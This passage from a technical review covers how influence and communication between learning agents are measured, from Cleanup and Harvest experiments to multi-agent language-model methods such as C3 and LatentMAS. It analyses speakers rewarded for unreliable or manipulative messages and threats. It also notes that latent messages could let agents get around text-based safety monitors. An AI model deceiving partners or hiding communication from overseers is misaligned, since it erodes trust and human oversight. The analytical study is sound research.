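Five agents play each game and earn 1 point for every apple they collect. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and an agent can't collect apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, so greedy picking destroys the supply. An agent can also give up 1 point to fire a beam that takes 50 points from any agent it hits. In both games, each agent gains in the short term by letting others clean the river or limit their picking, but all would do better if everyone cooperated.

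In the first experiment, some agents earned a reward for influencing others through their actions. The second experiment rewarded influence through messages. The third rewarded influence through actions again, but used the model of other agents. The table gives the group's total reward at the end of training. A3C is the standard reinforcement-learning method that all the agents were based on. Inequity aversion is an earlier method that penalises agents whose rewards differ too much from the group's, so agents must be able to see one another's rewards.

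| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| A3C with no influence reward | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence through actions, with a model of other agents | 392 | 588 |

Every version of the influence reward beat plain A3C, but none beat inequity aversion in both games. In the first experiment, rewarding influence through messages did slightly worse than rewarding it through actions.

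The plain A3C agents lacked both the influence reward and a channel, so comparing against them doesn't isolate the effect of the influence reward. A better control is the agents that had a channel but trained their message head on the environment's reward alone. The agents with the influence reward learned faster than these and collected significantly more reward for most of training. The influence reward also raised the group's total reward in the other two experiments, which had similar controls.

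Jaques and colleagues searched at random over training settings and plotted each method's best setting, with five random seeds. They also dropped any Harvest seed in which an agent never learned to collect apples. This was reasonable, because a group with one fewer harvester can preserve the apple supply more easily, which makes its total reward misleadingly high. But the remaining seeds can't be used to estimate how often training fails this way. The influence reward kept its advantage when the researchers averaged over each method's five best settings, and when they adjusted the total reward for inequality between agents.

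The first experiment shows that rewarding influence can produce communication without a channel. In one Cleanup run, a single agent with the influence reward learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so a neighbour that saw it move could infer that there was an apple out of view. In a separate test, one agent could release another from a box. Agents trained with the influence reward opened the box in 88% of episodes, while plain A3C agents never did. Opening it earned a large influence reward because it changed what the trapped agent did next.

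### Evidence that the messages were useful

In Cleanup, the best setting for the message head was α = 0, so the speakers learned what to say only from the reward for influence. Jaques and colleagues take this as a sign that influence alone can be enough to train an effective message policy. The result doesn't show that adding the environment's reward would have made the speakers worse, because α = 0 was one part of the best combination in a random search, and the best combination in Harvest had α = 1.

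When the researchers looked only at the few timesteps with above-average influence, they found a strong association between messages and listeners' next actions. They conclude that listeners pay attention selectively, when it benefits them. The association only weakly supports that conclusion, because it would be expected after selecting the moments when messages changed actions the most, and accidental reactions to messages could be just as rare.

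The most direct evidence is that, across 100 combinations of settings and seeds, agents that were more open to influence through messages also tended to collect more apples themselves, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Jaques and colleagues infer that the messages contained useful information. But a better learning rate could improve both an agent's harvesting and its use of messages, even if neither skill helped the other. In Harvest, openness to influence also accounts for only about 12% of the variation in reward.

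### The listener's freedom to ignore messages

Jaques and colleagues concede that one agent may use its actions to influence another in a non-cooperative way. They argue that messages avoid this problem because a listener can ignore them and its actions are trained only on the environment's reward. A listener should therefore change its action only if the message helps it earn more reward, so an influential message must be useful to the listener.

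They caution that although a speaker that sends unreliable messages will lose its influence over time in their games, this may not happen in a one-shot encounter. Suppose a driver has learned over thousands of journeys that scouts tell the truth, and then meets a scout that lies. The driver could ignore the report but has no reason to. A listener whose training has ended is in much the same position with every speaker, because its network no longer changes. A speaker can mislead it indefinitely unless the listener's memory allows it to notice bad advice during an episode.

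The argument also assumes that the listener has finished learning. An untrained network reacts to different symbols in arbitrary ways, and a speaker can be rewarded for causing those reactions before the listener has learned which reactions are harmful. Jaques and colleagues raised β gradually, which gives listeners some time to learn first. In the message experiments, though, the best settings raised β to its full value much sooner than in the first experiment. Even late in training, a speaker may find a rare message that provokes a reaction the listener has never had reason to correct.

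Conflicting interests are a third difficulty. Jaques and colleagues cite the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, who found in 1982 that less information passes between agents as their interests diverge. The influence reward complicates this result by changing the speaker's incentives. With α = 0, a speaker's message head gets no reward for apples, so it has no incentive to send a rival away from them. This may help explain why α = 0 worked well in Cleanup, though the experiments don't test it. With a positive α, a speaker could do best by telling the truth often enough to keep its influence and lying when there are apples to gain.

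Threats are a problem even for a fully trained listener. Suppose a symbol means that the speaker will fire its beam unless the listener cleans the river. The message is influential because the listener is better off obeying it than ignoring it and losing 50 points. But the listener would be better off still if the speaker couldn't make threats. Jaques and colleagues report no threats between their agents, although the rules of both games allow them.

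### How unreliable speakers can earn more

Like CIC, the average influence reward can't exceed the entropy of the messages, so a speaker can earn a high reward only if its messages vary. The best Cleanup setting had nine symbols, so the limit was ln 9, or 2.20 nats per listener.

The need for variety can discourage honesty. Suppose half of all roads are blocked, and a driver that can't see the road follows the scout's report whenever the report is more likely to be true than false. The second column shows the driver's success. The third shows the scout's average reward if q is the scout's own policy at that moment, and the last shows the average reward if q is the probability of each message given only what the driver can see.

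| Reports that are true | Driver's correct turns | Scout's reward, using its own policy | Scout's reward, using what the driver sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.693 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.325 | 0.693 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.562 | 0.693 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.673 | 0.693 |

In the third column, the scout's reward rises as its reports become less reliable. When 90% of reports are true, the reward is 0.11 nats for each true report, because the driver was likely to hear it anyway, and 2.30 for each false one. Training would therefore push the scout towards more false reports. The driver can ignore the scout, but has no reason to until the reports are no better than guesses. Until then, the driver does better with the scout than without it, though much worse than with an honest one.

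The last column removes the incentive to lie but adds no incentive to be accurate. Jaques and colleagues' formula for influence conditions q on the listener's view, which corresponds to this column. However, the simplest implementation samples from the speaker's current policy, which corresponds to the other column. A positive α would favour accurate reports in either case if the scout shared the driver's interests.

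Agents with the influence reward matched their symbols to their own actions more consistently than agents with the same channel but no influence reward. This is evidence of positive signalling, but not of listening.

### Biases for signalling and listening

Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) tried the influence reward on two new tasks in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* and found no significant benefit on either. They point out that, if the listener stays the same, the messages that influence it most don't depend on what the speaker sees. The reward therefore gives the speaker no reason to send different messages in different situations.

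Eccles and colleagues' own method addresses the problem that neither agent has a reason to start communicating. If the speaker's messages carry no information, the listener should ignore them, and if the listener ignores every message, the speaker gains nothing by sending informative ones. The method adds a separate training term, or bias, for each agent to get one of them started without the other.

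The bias for positive signalling encourages a speaker to use all its messages overall while being fairly predictable in any one situation. The speaker minimises

L_signal = −E[ λ H(π̄) − (H(m | x) − H_target)² ],

where π̄ is its average message policy over all situations, x is its history of observations and actions, and λ sets the balance between the two parts. H_target is usually about half the maximum entropy, or 1.5 nats for a speaker with 20 messages.

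Maximising the mutual information between messages and histories would make the speaker completely predictable in each situation. Eccles and colleagues found that this led to poor solutions, and they suggest that a predictable speaker has trouble changing which message it sends. With two messages, a speaker that nearly always sends A in some situation can switch to B only by passing through a stage where it sends both equally often, and the training term penalises that stage. Setting a moderate target for entropy instead makes it easier to switch.

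The bias for positive listening encourages the listener's policy to depend on the messages it has received:

L_listen = −Σ_a | π(a | x) − π̄(a | x′) |.

Here x is the listener's history, and x′ is that history without the messages. The sum is twice the total variation distance between the two policies. The program computes π̄ by running the listener's network a second time with zeros in place of all the messages, and it trains that output to predict the listener's actual policy. The network learns to treat zeros as an average over messages, so a blank input is no longer outside its training. Unlike one-step CIC, this measure covers all the speaker's earlier messages, so it can detect delayed effects.

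In the first task, the speaker and the listener each saw a different handwritten digit, and the listener had to give the sum. Without communication, the listener could succeed only 10% of the time, and Eccles and colleagues counted a run as good if success exceeded 20%. In the second task, Treasure Hunt, one agent could easily find treasure at the bottom of a tunnel, but only the other agent, which had to search the tunnels, could reach it. A run was good if it scored above 13, the best result in 50 runs without communication. The table also covers 50 runs for each of the four conditions that have figures for both tasks.

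| Added to training | Good runs, digit sums | Good runs, Treasure Hunt | Average reward, Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 28% | 12.45 |
| Signalling bias | 98% | 84% | 14.22 |
| Listening bias | 88% | 64% | 13.94 |
| Both biases | 100% | 94% | 15.14 |
| Influence reward for the speaker | 0% | Not reported | No significant gain |

Eccles and colleagues also measured how much each agent could gain by making the best use of the channel, given its partner's current behaviour. With the listening bias, the speaker's potential gain rose before the listener's, while with the signalling bias the listener's rose first. Each bias, applied to one agent, thus gave the other something to learn from. The speaker with only the influence reward seems never to have influenced the listener. If a listener reacts in the same way to every message, no message has any influence, and the speaker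 can't learn from the reward which to send more often. The reward may therefore work better at strengthening an existing reaction than at creating one.

The researchers used a message intervention to check that the Treasure Hunt agents were communicating. After 100 timesteps, they replaced all messages with the symbol most closely associated with one tunnel. In a typical run, the listener then reached that tunnel in 36 timesteps on average, compared with 101 without the intervention. But the biases didn't guarantee a good code. In many runs, the speaker reported on only one tunnel and left the listener to search the others.

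NeurIPS 2019, which accepted the paper, had encouraged Eccles and colleagues to include the Treasure Hunt comparison whichever method it favoured. The influence reward failed in Treasure Hunt, but the task differed from those in the original experiments and the agents shared all their rewards, so this was not a direct replication. *An Open Source Implementation of Sequential Social Dilemma Games* (Vinitsky, Jaques and colleagues, 2019) released code for Cleanup and Harvest that makes closer tests possible. A master's thesis from Utrecht University, *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, combined curiosity with empowerment, a reward for having control over future events, in the same two games and found no conclusive evidence that such rewards made a difference. This is only weak evidence against the influence reward, because the thesis used a different learning algorithm,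 PPO, without tuning its settings, and PPO failed in Harvest altogether.

### When the listener earns a reward for reacting

The listening bias undermines the argument that a listener is free to ignore messages, because ignoring them now lowers its reward. Suppose a driver can see which road is clear and earns 1 for taking it, while a scout sends one of two messages at random. The driver earns 1 if it ignores the scout. If it follows the messages, it takes the clear road only half the time, but the distance in the listening bias is 1 instead of 0, so it earns 0.5 + w, where w is the weight of the bias. Following random messages therefore earns more whenever w is above 0.5. For a driver that can't see the road, following them earns more at any positive weight.

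If the scout also had an influence reward, both agents could earn the maximum from meaningless messages. Jaques and colleagues did something similar in their first experiment, where the best Cleanup setting gave the influence reward to both the influencing agent and the influenced one. They didn't do this in the message experiments, so their argument about free listeners still applies there.

Eccles and colleagues acknowledge that most ways of reacting to messages are unhelpful, and that both biases could make an agent easier to exploit when interests conflict. They regard the biases mainly as a way to get agents to start using a channel, after which the environment's reward can shape the messages. A NeurIPS reviewer questioned the long-term usefulness of the listening bias. Phasing it out once the agents had begun to communicate would restore the listener's reason to ignore bad messages.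 It would also make later CIC scores easier to interpret, since a high score means little while the listener is rewarded for producing it.

### Lazy language-model agents

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, use an influence reward to stop one language-model agent from leaving the work to another. They build on ReMA, a system in which a planning agent and a reasoning agent take turns to solve a mathematics problem. Both agents are the same model with different instructions, and they learn from whether the final answer is correct. Under ReMA's training, the reasoning agent often became "lazy", sending blank messages or repeating the plan. Accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after.

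Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to ReMA dividing each conversation's training signal by its number of turns. If two conversations reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in four, each turn of the shorter one gets twice the weight. Lazy conversations tend to be short, so training reinforces them. Zhang and colleagues also say that short failures receive a smaller penalty, but the division makes their penalty per turn larger. Their explanation therefore works only for lazy conversations that succeed.

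Their system, Dr. MAMR, removes this division and adds a reward for influence. To estimate the influence of a step, meaning one agent's contribution at one turn, the program deletes it from the conversation and recalculates the probability of the step that actually came next:

Δ = log p(next step | conversation without the step) − log p(next step | full conversation).

It then averages Δ over similar steps from other attempts, so the estimate depends less on exact wording. Zhang and colleagues call this "Shapley-inspired". A Shapley value is a participant's average contribution across all possible groups of participants. Computing true Shapley values would require too many extra runs, so the program averages over similar steps instead.

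The sign in the printed formula may be a misprint. If the next step has probability 0.5 with the message and 0.1 without it, Δ is −1.61, although the message made the next step five times as likely. Adding Δ to the reward with a positive weight would discourage such messages. With the sign reversed, the average of Δ over next steps sampled from the model given the full conversation equals the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the message. That average would be close to Jaques and colleagues' reward, but computed by deleting the message instead of averaging over alternative messages.

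Dr. MAMR adds the influence score and a restart score to the signal from the final answer. The reasoning agent can choose to discard its earlier work and begin again, and the restart score measures how discarding that work changes the probability of the final answer the agent gave. The agent earns a reward if the restart made a correct answer more likely or a wrong one less likely, and a penalty if it did the opposite. Unlike the influence score, the restart score therefore depends on whether the influence was in the right direction.

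The results below are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks for two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model. The single agent used the same base model and a similar training method.

| Model size | Single agent | ReMA | Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55.08% | 51.97% | 58.43% |
| 14 billion parameters | 58.05% | 57.24% | 62.49% |

Dr. MAMR beat ReMA by 6.5 points with the smaller model and 5.3 with the larger one. To measure the influence reward's contribution, Zhang and colleagues trained the smaller model without it. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of difficult competition problems, fell from 52.34% to 45.31%. It fell less when they instead restored the division by turns (to 47.85%) or removed restarts (to 50.58%). Accuracy on the AIME 2024 exam fell from 20% to 13.33%, which is less informative because the difference is only two of 30 problems.

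During training, the reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero under ReMA but rose under Dr. MAMR. Agents rewarded for influence should become more influential, so the gains in accuracy are better evidence that the agents were doing useful work. The argument about free listeners gives little reassurance here because no listener learns from the final answer alone. Each agent's reply is also a message that can earn a reward for influence, and both agents share one set of weights. The reward for correct answers therefore has to prevent the agents from becoming influential in unhelpful ways.

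### Rewards for particular kinds of influence

Other researchers specify what the influence should achieve. *PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) combines influence with curiosity by rewarding agents for leading others to discover new situations. An agent then has less to gain from random messages if the reactions they cause don't lead to new situations.

In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) reward agents for control over future states instead of influence over other agents' actions. A self-interested agent tries to increase its own control, and an altruistic one tries to increase another agent's. Influence that leaves the other agent with fewer options would count against an altruistic agent, but could earn full reward under Jaques and colleagues' scheme. Shah and colleagues tested physically interacting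 agents without a message channel. Two self-interested agents joined by a tendon cooperated when they were similarly strong, but otherwise the stronger one dominated.

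## From a changed action to a changed outcome

A message can change a listener's next action without affecting how an episode ends. It can also leave the next action unchanged but determine the ending many steps later. To measure a message's effect on the outcome, an experimenter has to replace it and let the agents carry on from there. A large effect may be harmful, so its size alone doesn't show whether the message helped.

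### What a one-step score misses

One-step CIC misses the effect of a report that a driver remembers and acts on later. It can also miss the effect of a message that the driver must combine with a later one. Suppose a scout sends "same" or "opposite", followed by "left" or "right", and the driver combines the two. The opening message has no immediate effect because the driver can't act on it alone. If the experimenter changes it from "same" to "opposite" and replays the recorded "left", the driver turns right instead of left. But if the scout sees the altered opening and chooses its next message again, it sends "right" and the driver still turns left, so the change has no effect on the turn.

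A one-step score can also overstate how much messages affect the outcome. If two roads reach the destination equally quickly, a driver that obeys every message can have the highest possible CIC even though the messages don't change its arrival time.

For larger environments, Lowe and colleagues suggest sampling a few messages and following the agents near the speaker for a limited number of timesteps, but they leave the details to later work. An agent with four possible actions can produce over a million action sequences in ten timesteps, so the experimenter would have to compare samples of behaviour or a summary, such as where each agent ends up. If the time limit is too short, the test misses delayed effects. A longer limit gives chance differences more time to build up, so the experimenter may need more runs.

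Mutual information can cover longer periods too. Peters and colleagues write speaker consistency as a difference between entropies,

I(m; τ) = H(m) − H(m | τ),

where τ is everything the speaker has seen and done so far. The corresponding score for a listener would be H(τ′) − H(τ′ | m), where τ′ is what the listener sees and does after the message. Neither formula includes an intervention, so the payoff-table game would still fool a listener's score computed from a log of past episodes.

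### Running each alternative to the end

*The Trace Is the State* introduces C3, short for credit assignment by counterfactual continuation. The method estimates what one message was worth to a team of language-model agents that earns a single reward at the end of a task, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It works as follows:

1. Run the team normally and record everything the agents read and write.
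2. Choose a message and reset the team to the record as it stood just before the speaker wrote it.
3. Draw n alternative messages from the speaker, giving it exactly the context it had.
4. Insert each alternative in turn and let the later agents finish the task several times.
5. Average the final rewards for each alternative.
6. Subtract from each average the mean reward of the other alternatives.

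If Q_j is the average reward after message j, and every message gets the same number of runs, the message's score is

A_j = Q_j − (1/(n − 1)) Σ_{k≠j} Q_k.

Suppose a planner writes four alternative plans, and the team tries each one four times. The plans succeed four times, twice, once and once. The best plan has an average reward of 1 and the other three average 0.33, so its score is the difference, 0.67. Including the plan in its own baseline would reduce the score to 0.5.

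C3 holds fixed only what came before the message. Agents that speak later can write different messages in response to each alternative, so the score includes their adjustments, as when the scout corrects for its altered opening. Like other resampling methods, C3 avoids the shift in inputs that deleting a message causes, but it gives a score of zero to a speaker that always sends the same message.

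As with other replays, the estimate is unbiased if the record contains everything that affects what happens next. The record in *The Trace Is the State* is complete by design because each agent's prompt contains only the task, earlier messages and fixed instructions. Teams that use tools also have to log each call's inputs, outputs, software versions and side effects, the contents of any lasting memory, and the decisions about which agent acts next.

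Sometimes the experimenter can redraw a random input instead of recording it. For example, if a search engine returns varying results, running a new search adds noise but keeps the estimate unbiased, as long as the results still follow the same distribution. The estimate can be biased if something relevant is neither recorded nor redrawn. Suppose an agent deleted a file during the original run. Restoring the text of the conversation doesn't restore the file, so the replacement runs start from a different state than the one in which the original message was sent. The paper recommends assuming that a system has hidden state of this kind unless someone can show otherwise.

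### How many runs an estimate needs

Even when C3 is unbiased, its estimates vary by chance. Let s² be the variance of the outcome given a message, and B the total number of runs, divided equally among n messages. Each message gets B/n runs, so its average has a variance of s²n/B. The other messages' average has a variance of s²n/(B(n − 1)). Adding the two gives

variance = s²n² / (B(n − 1)).

A task that succeeds half the time has s² = 0.25. With four messages and 16 runs, the variance is 0.25 × 16/(16 × 3) = 0.083, so the standard error is about 0.29. The best plan's score of 0.67 is only a little over two standard errors from zero, and choosing the best of four plans after seeing the results exaggerates its advantage. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 133 runs.

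The formula assumes that outcomes are equally variable after every message. *The Trace Is the State* tested the formula on six team designs, whose agents wrote between two and ten messages per task. The observed variance was 0.90 to 1.07 times the predicted variance. For a fixed number of runs, the variance is lowest when n = 2, but this allows only one comparison between messages.

The formula also treats the alternatives as fixed, although a different set would change the baseline. For the two-agent team in the paper, with four alternatives and four runs each, the formula gives a standard error of about 0.18. Accounting for the choice of alternatives raises this to about 0.24, based on the reported differences in value between them. An auditor who wants to know how a message compares with the speaker's usual ones should use the larger figure.

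The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula, but messages in larger teams can still be harder to rank. To test this, the researchers split each message's four runs into two pairs and used each pair to rank the alternatives. They measured agreement between the two rankings by rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and averages 0 when they are unrelated. Each row below is for the first message in the task.

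| Team | Variance in the messages' true values | Chance variance of a four-run average | Agreement between rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, one turn each | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.64 |
| Two agents, two turns each | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.46 |
| Three agents in a chain | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.16 |
| Five agents in a chain | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.15 |
| Ten agents in a chain | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.01 |

Agreement falls mainly because the alternatives become closer in value. In the ten-agent chain, the opening agent only restates the problem, and its wording has little effect on an answer that nine other agents help produce. Ranking its messages as reliably as the two-agent team's plans would take roughly 100 runs per message in each half of the comparison, instead of two.

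### Comparing C3 with a trained predictor

An approach that needs less compute is to train a critic, a model that predicts the final reward from a message and its context without running the later agents. The researchers trained one on 400 situations from the two-agent team, each with four alternative plans and four runs per plan. They tested it on 100 new situations, using 16 further runs of each plan as a reference.

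C3's rankings, based on four runs per plan, had an average rank correlation of 0.69 with the reference, compared with 0.29 for the critic's rankings. A second reference, also based on 16 runs per plan, had a correlation of only 0.73 with the first, so C3 came close to the agreement between the two references with a quarter of the runs. In the situations where every method ranked the plans, the correlations were 0.70 for C3 and 0.76 for the second reference.

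Training the critic on up to four times as much data didn't close the gap, but the critic was built on a small language model, and a larger one might do better. The critic also needs no new runs to score a message. The averages leave out situations where a method rated all four plans equally, so they describe how well the methods rank plans when the choice appears to matter.

The researchers also used C3's scores to train the two-agent team. With answers limited to 512 tokens, the team solved 82.8% of the problems in the MATH500 benchmark. A team trained with a critic solved 69.3%, and one that gave every message in a run the same credit solved 74.5%. C3's advantage over the critic was much smaller with a limit of 2,048 tokens. The C3 team then averaged 65.3% on four benchmarks, compared with 64.2% for the critic team and 63.0% before training. The untrained team already solved 88.5% of MATH500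 under the longer limit, so part of the gain under the shorter one may have come from learning to finish within the limit.

### Influence has no direction

The runs that C3 collects can also measure influence. *The Trace Is the State* defines it as the mutual information between the choice of message, J, and what follows, which can be the later agents' full text, their final answer or the reward. The answer is part of the text, and the reward depends only on the answer, so

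I(J; reward) ≤ I(J; answer) ≤ I(J; text).

If one plan always leads to the wrong answer 12 and another to the wrong answer 15, the choice between them has 0.693 nats of influence on the answer and none on the reward. With four messages and four runs per message, chance differences make the estimated influence on a yes-or-no reward about 0.09 nats too high on average.

Even influence on the reward doesn't show whether a message helped. Suppose a team succeeds half the time after its usual plan. A new plan that raises success to 90% and one that lowers it to 10% have the same influence, because mutual information measures only how much the outcomes differ. C3 would score the new plans at +0.4 and −0.4.

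### Corrected answers and corrupted ones

*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether messages help language-model agents that have their own evidence. A speaker drafted an answer, and a listener gave the final one after reading its own evidence, such as retrieved passages or the structure of a database. The researchers replaced the draft with a neutral placeholder, showed it as written, or reversed its conclusion. They used five listeners and five benchmarks, and counted a question as solvable if the listener answered it correctly in at least two of three attempts without the draft.

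The draft led listeners to give up a correct answer on 297 of 2,667 solvable questions, or 11.1%. The rate reached 32% for one combination of listener and benchmark. These figures include questions where the draft was right, so the rate after a wrong draft was probably higher. In 77 of the 82 cases the researchers examined, the listener gave the same wrong answer as the speaker, which general confusion wouldn't explain.

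The reversed drafts kept the original citations and format. Turning a correct conclusion into a wrong one lowered accuracy in all 11 combinations tested, and correcting a wrong conclusion raised it in all 11. When the researchers changed only the answer line and one sentence, the effect was statistically significant in only four of nine combinations, so the supporting reasoning probably also contributes. Giving listeners another attempt didn't explain the result. In one test on database questions, 17 correct answers became wrong after the listener saw the draft, compared with two when it tried again without the draft.

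Gong and colleagues take the harm from wrong drafts as evidence that listeners can't ignore messages effectively, since decision theory holds that extra information can't hurt a decision-maker who is free to ignore it. But that principle applies to the average over all messages. Even a listener that weighs advice perfectly will sometimes be misled by a speaker that is usually right. When listeners had their own evidence, the help and harm from drafts nearly cancelled out, which is more telling. A listener that knew when to trust the speaker should have gained more from the correct drafts than it lost from the wrong ones.

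Removing wrong drafts raised accuracy by between 1.7 and 10.9 percentage points on three benchmarks, but removing correct ones lowered it by between 20.7 and 25.4. A filter therefore has to be right often enough when it removes a draft. If p is the share of removed drafts that are wrong, removal helps when

p × gain > (1 − p) × loss.

The break-even share was about 66% on the database questions and 94% on one of the question-answering benchmarks.

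*Beyond Final Accuracy* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) measures the help and harm from messages separately. Three agents answered each question independently, and the researchers kept these initial answers and the reasoning behind them fixed. They then paired each agent as listener with each of the others as speaker and let the listener revise its answer. The correction rate is how often an initially wrong listener became right when the speaker was right. The preservation rate is how often an initially right listener stayed right when the speaker was wrong. In a control condition, the listener revised its answer without a message, which separates the effect of communication from that of thinking again.

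The results below are for Qwen3-4B on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

| What the listener receives | Correction rate | Preservation rate | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 6.9% | 98.3% | 52.6% |
| Speaker's answer | 38.8% | 80.2% | 59.5% |
| Speaker's answer and reasoning | 80.2% | 42.2% | 61.2% |

A listener that always copied the speaker would have a correction rate of 100% and a preservation rate of 0%, while one that never changed its answer would have the reverse. Both would average 50%, so the average doesn't measure how easily a listener is influenced.

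The percentages correspond to 116 cases of each kind. Compared with no message, full reasoning produced 85 more corrections and 65 more corruptions, a net gain of 20 correct answers in 232 cases. Estimated accuracy over the whole benchmark rose from 70.3% to 70.9%, and someone who saw only that change might conclude that the messages hardly mattered. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the average of the two rates was slightly lower with full reasoning (51.6%) than with no message (52.7%).

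The benefit also depends on how often the speaker is right when the two agents disagree. In this study each agent took both roles, so the speaker and the listener were right equally often in these disagreements. Suppose instead that the listener is initially right in 200 of 300 disagreements and the speaker in the other 100. At the MedQA rates, full reasoning would correct about 80 of the listener's answers and corrupt about 116, lowering its accuracy even though it responded to messages the same way as before.

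The outcome also depends on how listeners handle messages. When Li and colleagues gave listeners a structured procedure for checking messages, preservation rose and correction fell for every type of message they tested. Whether the procedure made listeners better at telling good advice from bad depended on the task and the type of message.

### Steadier play is not always better play

Some studies measure a property of behaviour that is useful in itself but isn't the outcome. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) measured how often agents switch actions between rounds. Pairs of language-model agents played ten rounds of four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Before each round, the agents in some pairs exchanged non-binding one-sentence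 messages.

Across 96 combinations of model, game and story, agents switched actions an average of 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% with them. Messages significantly reduced switching in 71 combinations and increased it in five. Most of the reduction came from two of the four models, Qwen and Granite, which nearly always alternated between actions when they couldn't communicate.

To find out what the messages were doing, the researchers replayed recorded games and changed only the current message. They replaced it with unrelated text, removed it, or attributed it to the other player. Let p be the probability that an agent chooses action A in one round, and p′ the probability in the next. The expected rate of switching is

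p(1 − p′) + (1 − p)p′ = (p′ − p)² + p(1 − p) + p′(1 − p′).

The squared term measures how much the policy changes between rounds, and the other two measure how uncertain the agent is in each round. If p goes from 0.9 to 0.1, expected switching is 0.82, of which 0.64 comes from the change in policy. If p stays at 0.9, expected switching is 0.18, all of it from uncertainty. In Qwen, messages reduced both the change in policy and the uncertainty.

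In another set of replays, the researchers inserted standardised messages that emphasised either mutual benefit or the sender's own interests. They tested each kind of message after both cooperative and uncooperative actions by the partner. The effect of the wording on switching depended on the partner's last action, so averaging over histories could have hidden part of the messages' influence.

Less switching doesn't necessarily mean higher rewards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both betrayed. Two players who alternated together between cooperation and betrayal would switch every round and average 2 points. A message that made them always betray each other would eliminate switching but halve their earnings. In the actual games, messages mostly encouraged steady cooperation, and average earnings rose by 0.40 to 1.04 points per round, depending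 on the game.

The rise in earnings is the difference between whole games with and without communication. The replays can't show how much a particular message contributed, because the partner's later actions stay as recorded even when the agent's choice changes. Measuring that would require continuing the game from the replaced message, as C3 does.

### When agents compete

When agents have different goals, a message can improve one agent's outcome at the other's expense. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues, 2021) studies this with a game played on a circle. Each agent has a target point, and the two targets are b degrees apart. The speaker sees its own target and sends a message. The listener sees only the message and chooses a point, and each agent's loss is the angle between that point and its own target. The agents have the same goal when b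 = 0, and one agent's gain is always the other's loss when b = 180. If the message carries no information, each agent's average loss is 90 degrees.

Agents using discrete symbols learned to communicate when their interests partly overlapped, but they passed on less information as their targets moved apart, and a negligible amount at 120 degrees. When speakers could send a continuous number instead, listeners seemed to receive much more information, even at 120 and 150 degrees. But the listeners were using the messages to work out their own targets, and the speakers' loss was usually almost the full angle between the two targets, which was worse for them than no communication.

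Suppose the targets are 150 degrees apart and the listener always finds its own. Compared with no communication, the listener's loss falls from 90 degrees to 0, while the speaker's rises from 90 to 150. Their total loss still falls from 180 to 150, so the channel appears to help if only the total is measured. Noukhovitch and colleagues call this manipulation and point out that neither total reward nor causal influence can distinguish it from communication. They propose also requiring that both agents do better than they would without communication.

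They also suggest choosing training settings by the sum of squared losses, which penalises unequal results. In the same example, the sum is 22,500 when the listener takes everything, 16,200 when each agent loses 90 degrees, and 11,250 when each loses 75. This measure correctly ranks the one-sided result below no communication. It can still favour a setting that leaves one agent worse off, so the researchers advise also checking each agent's loss.

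An agent that does well without communication may learn to withhold information. In one negotiation game, agents could choose which parts of their proposals to reveal. The agent that moved first took most of the items when neither could see the other's proposals, and it learned to hide its own. When the rules were changed so that both agents did badly without communication, both benefited from communicating.

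The condition that both agents benefit would also rule out threats like the one in Cleanup, where an agent cleans the river to avoid being fired on. C3 could miss the harm to the listener. If every message the speaker might send is an equally effective threat, they all lead to equal outcomes and each scores about zero. To detect the harm, the experimenter would also have to compare what the listener earns with what it would earn if the speaker couldn't make threats.

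## Testing latent messages between language models

When language models exchange internal states instead of text, an auditor can't see whether a message contains a solution, a copy of the question or nothing useful. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* that such messages are harder to debug and monitor, and that agents could use them to get around safety measures that work on text. An auditor can test what the messages contribute, without decoding them, by removing or replacing them.

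### How one model passes its internal state to another

A language model converts each token of its input into a vector, called an embedding, and passes these vectors through many layers. When writing text, it uses the last layer's hidden state to choose the next token, then adds that token to its input. At every layer, the key-value cache holds a key and a value for each position, so later positions can refer to earlier ones.

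LatentMAS, a system that Zou, Qiu and colleagues introduced in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), passes the cache from one agent to the next:

1. The speaker reads the question and its own instructions.
2. Instead of choosing a token, it feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input. It repeats this for a fixed number of steps, producing vectors that Zou and colleagues call latent thoughts.
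3. The program copies the speaker's cache from every layer. The copy covers the question, the instructions and the latent thoughts.
4. The program puts the copy in front of the listener's own cache, layer by layer, and the listener can then refer to those positions as if it had processed them itself.
5. The last agent in the chain writes an answer in ordinary text.

Hidden states differ statistically from the embeddings a model normally reads, so in step 2 the program first multiplies each hidden state by a matrix calculated from the model's existing weights. LatentMAS therefore needs no training, but it works only between compatible models.

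Zou and colleagues report up to 14.6% higher accuracy than single agents and agents that exchange text, with at least 70% fewer output tokens. They also prove that a listener given the cache produces the same output as one given the speaker's outputs directly, and call the transfer lossless. The proof concerns what reaches the listener, so it doesn't show that the listener's answer depends on any particular part of the cache.

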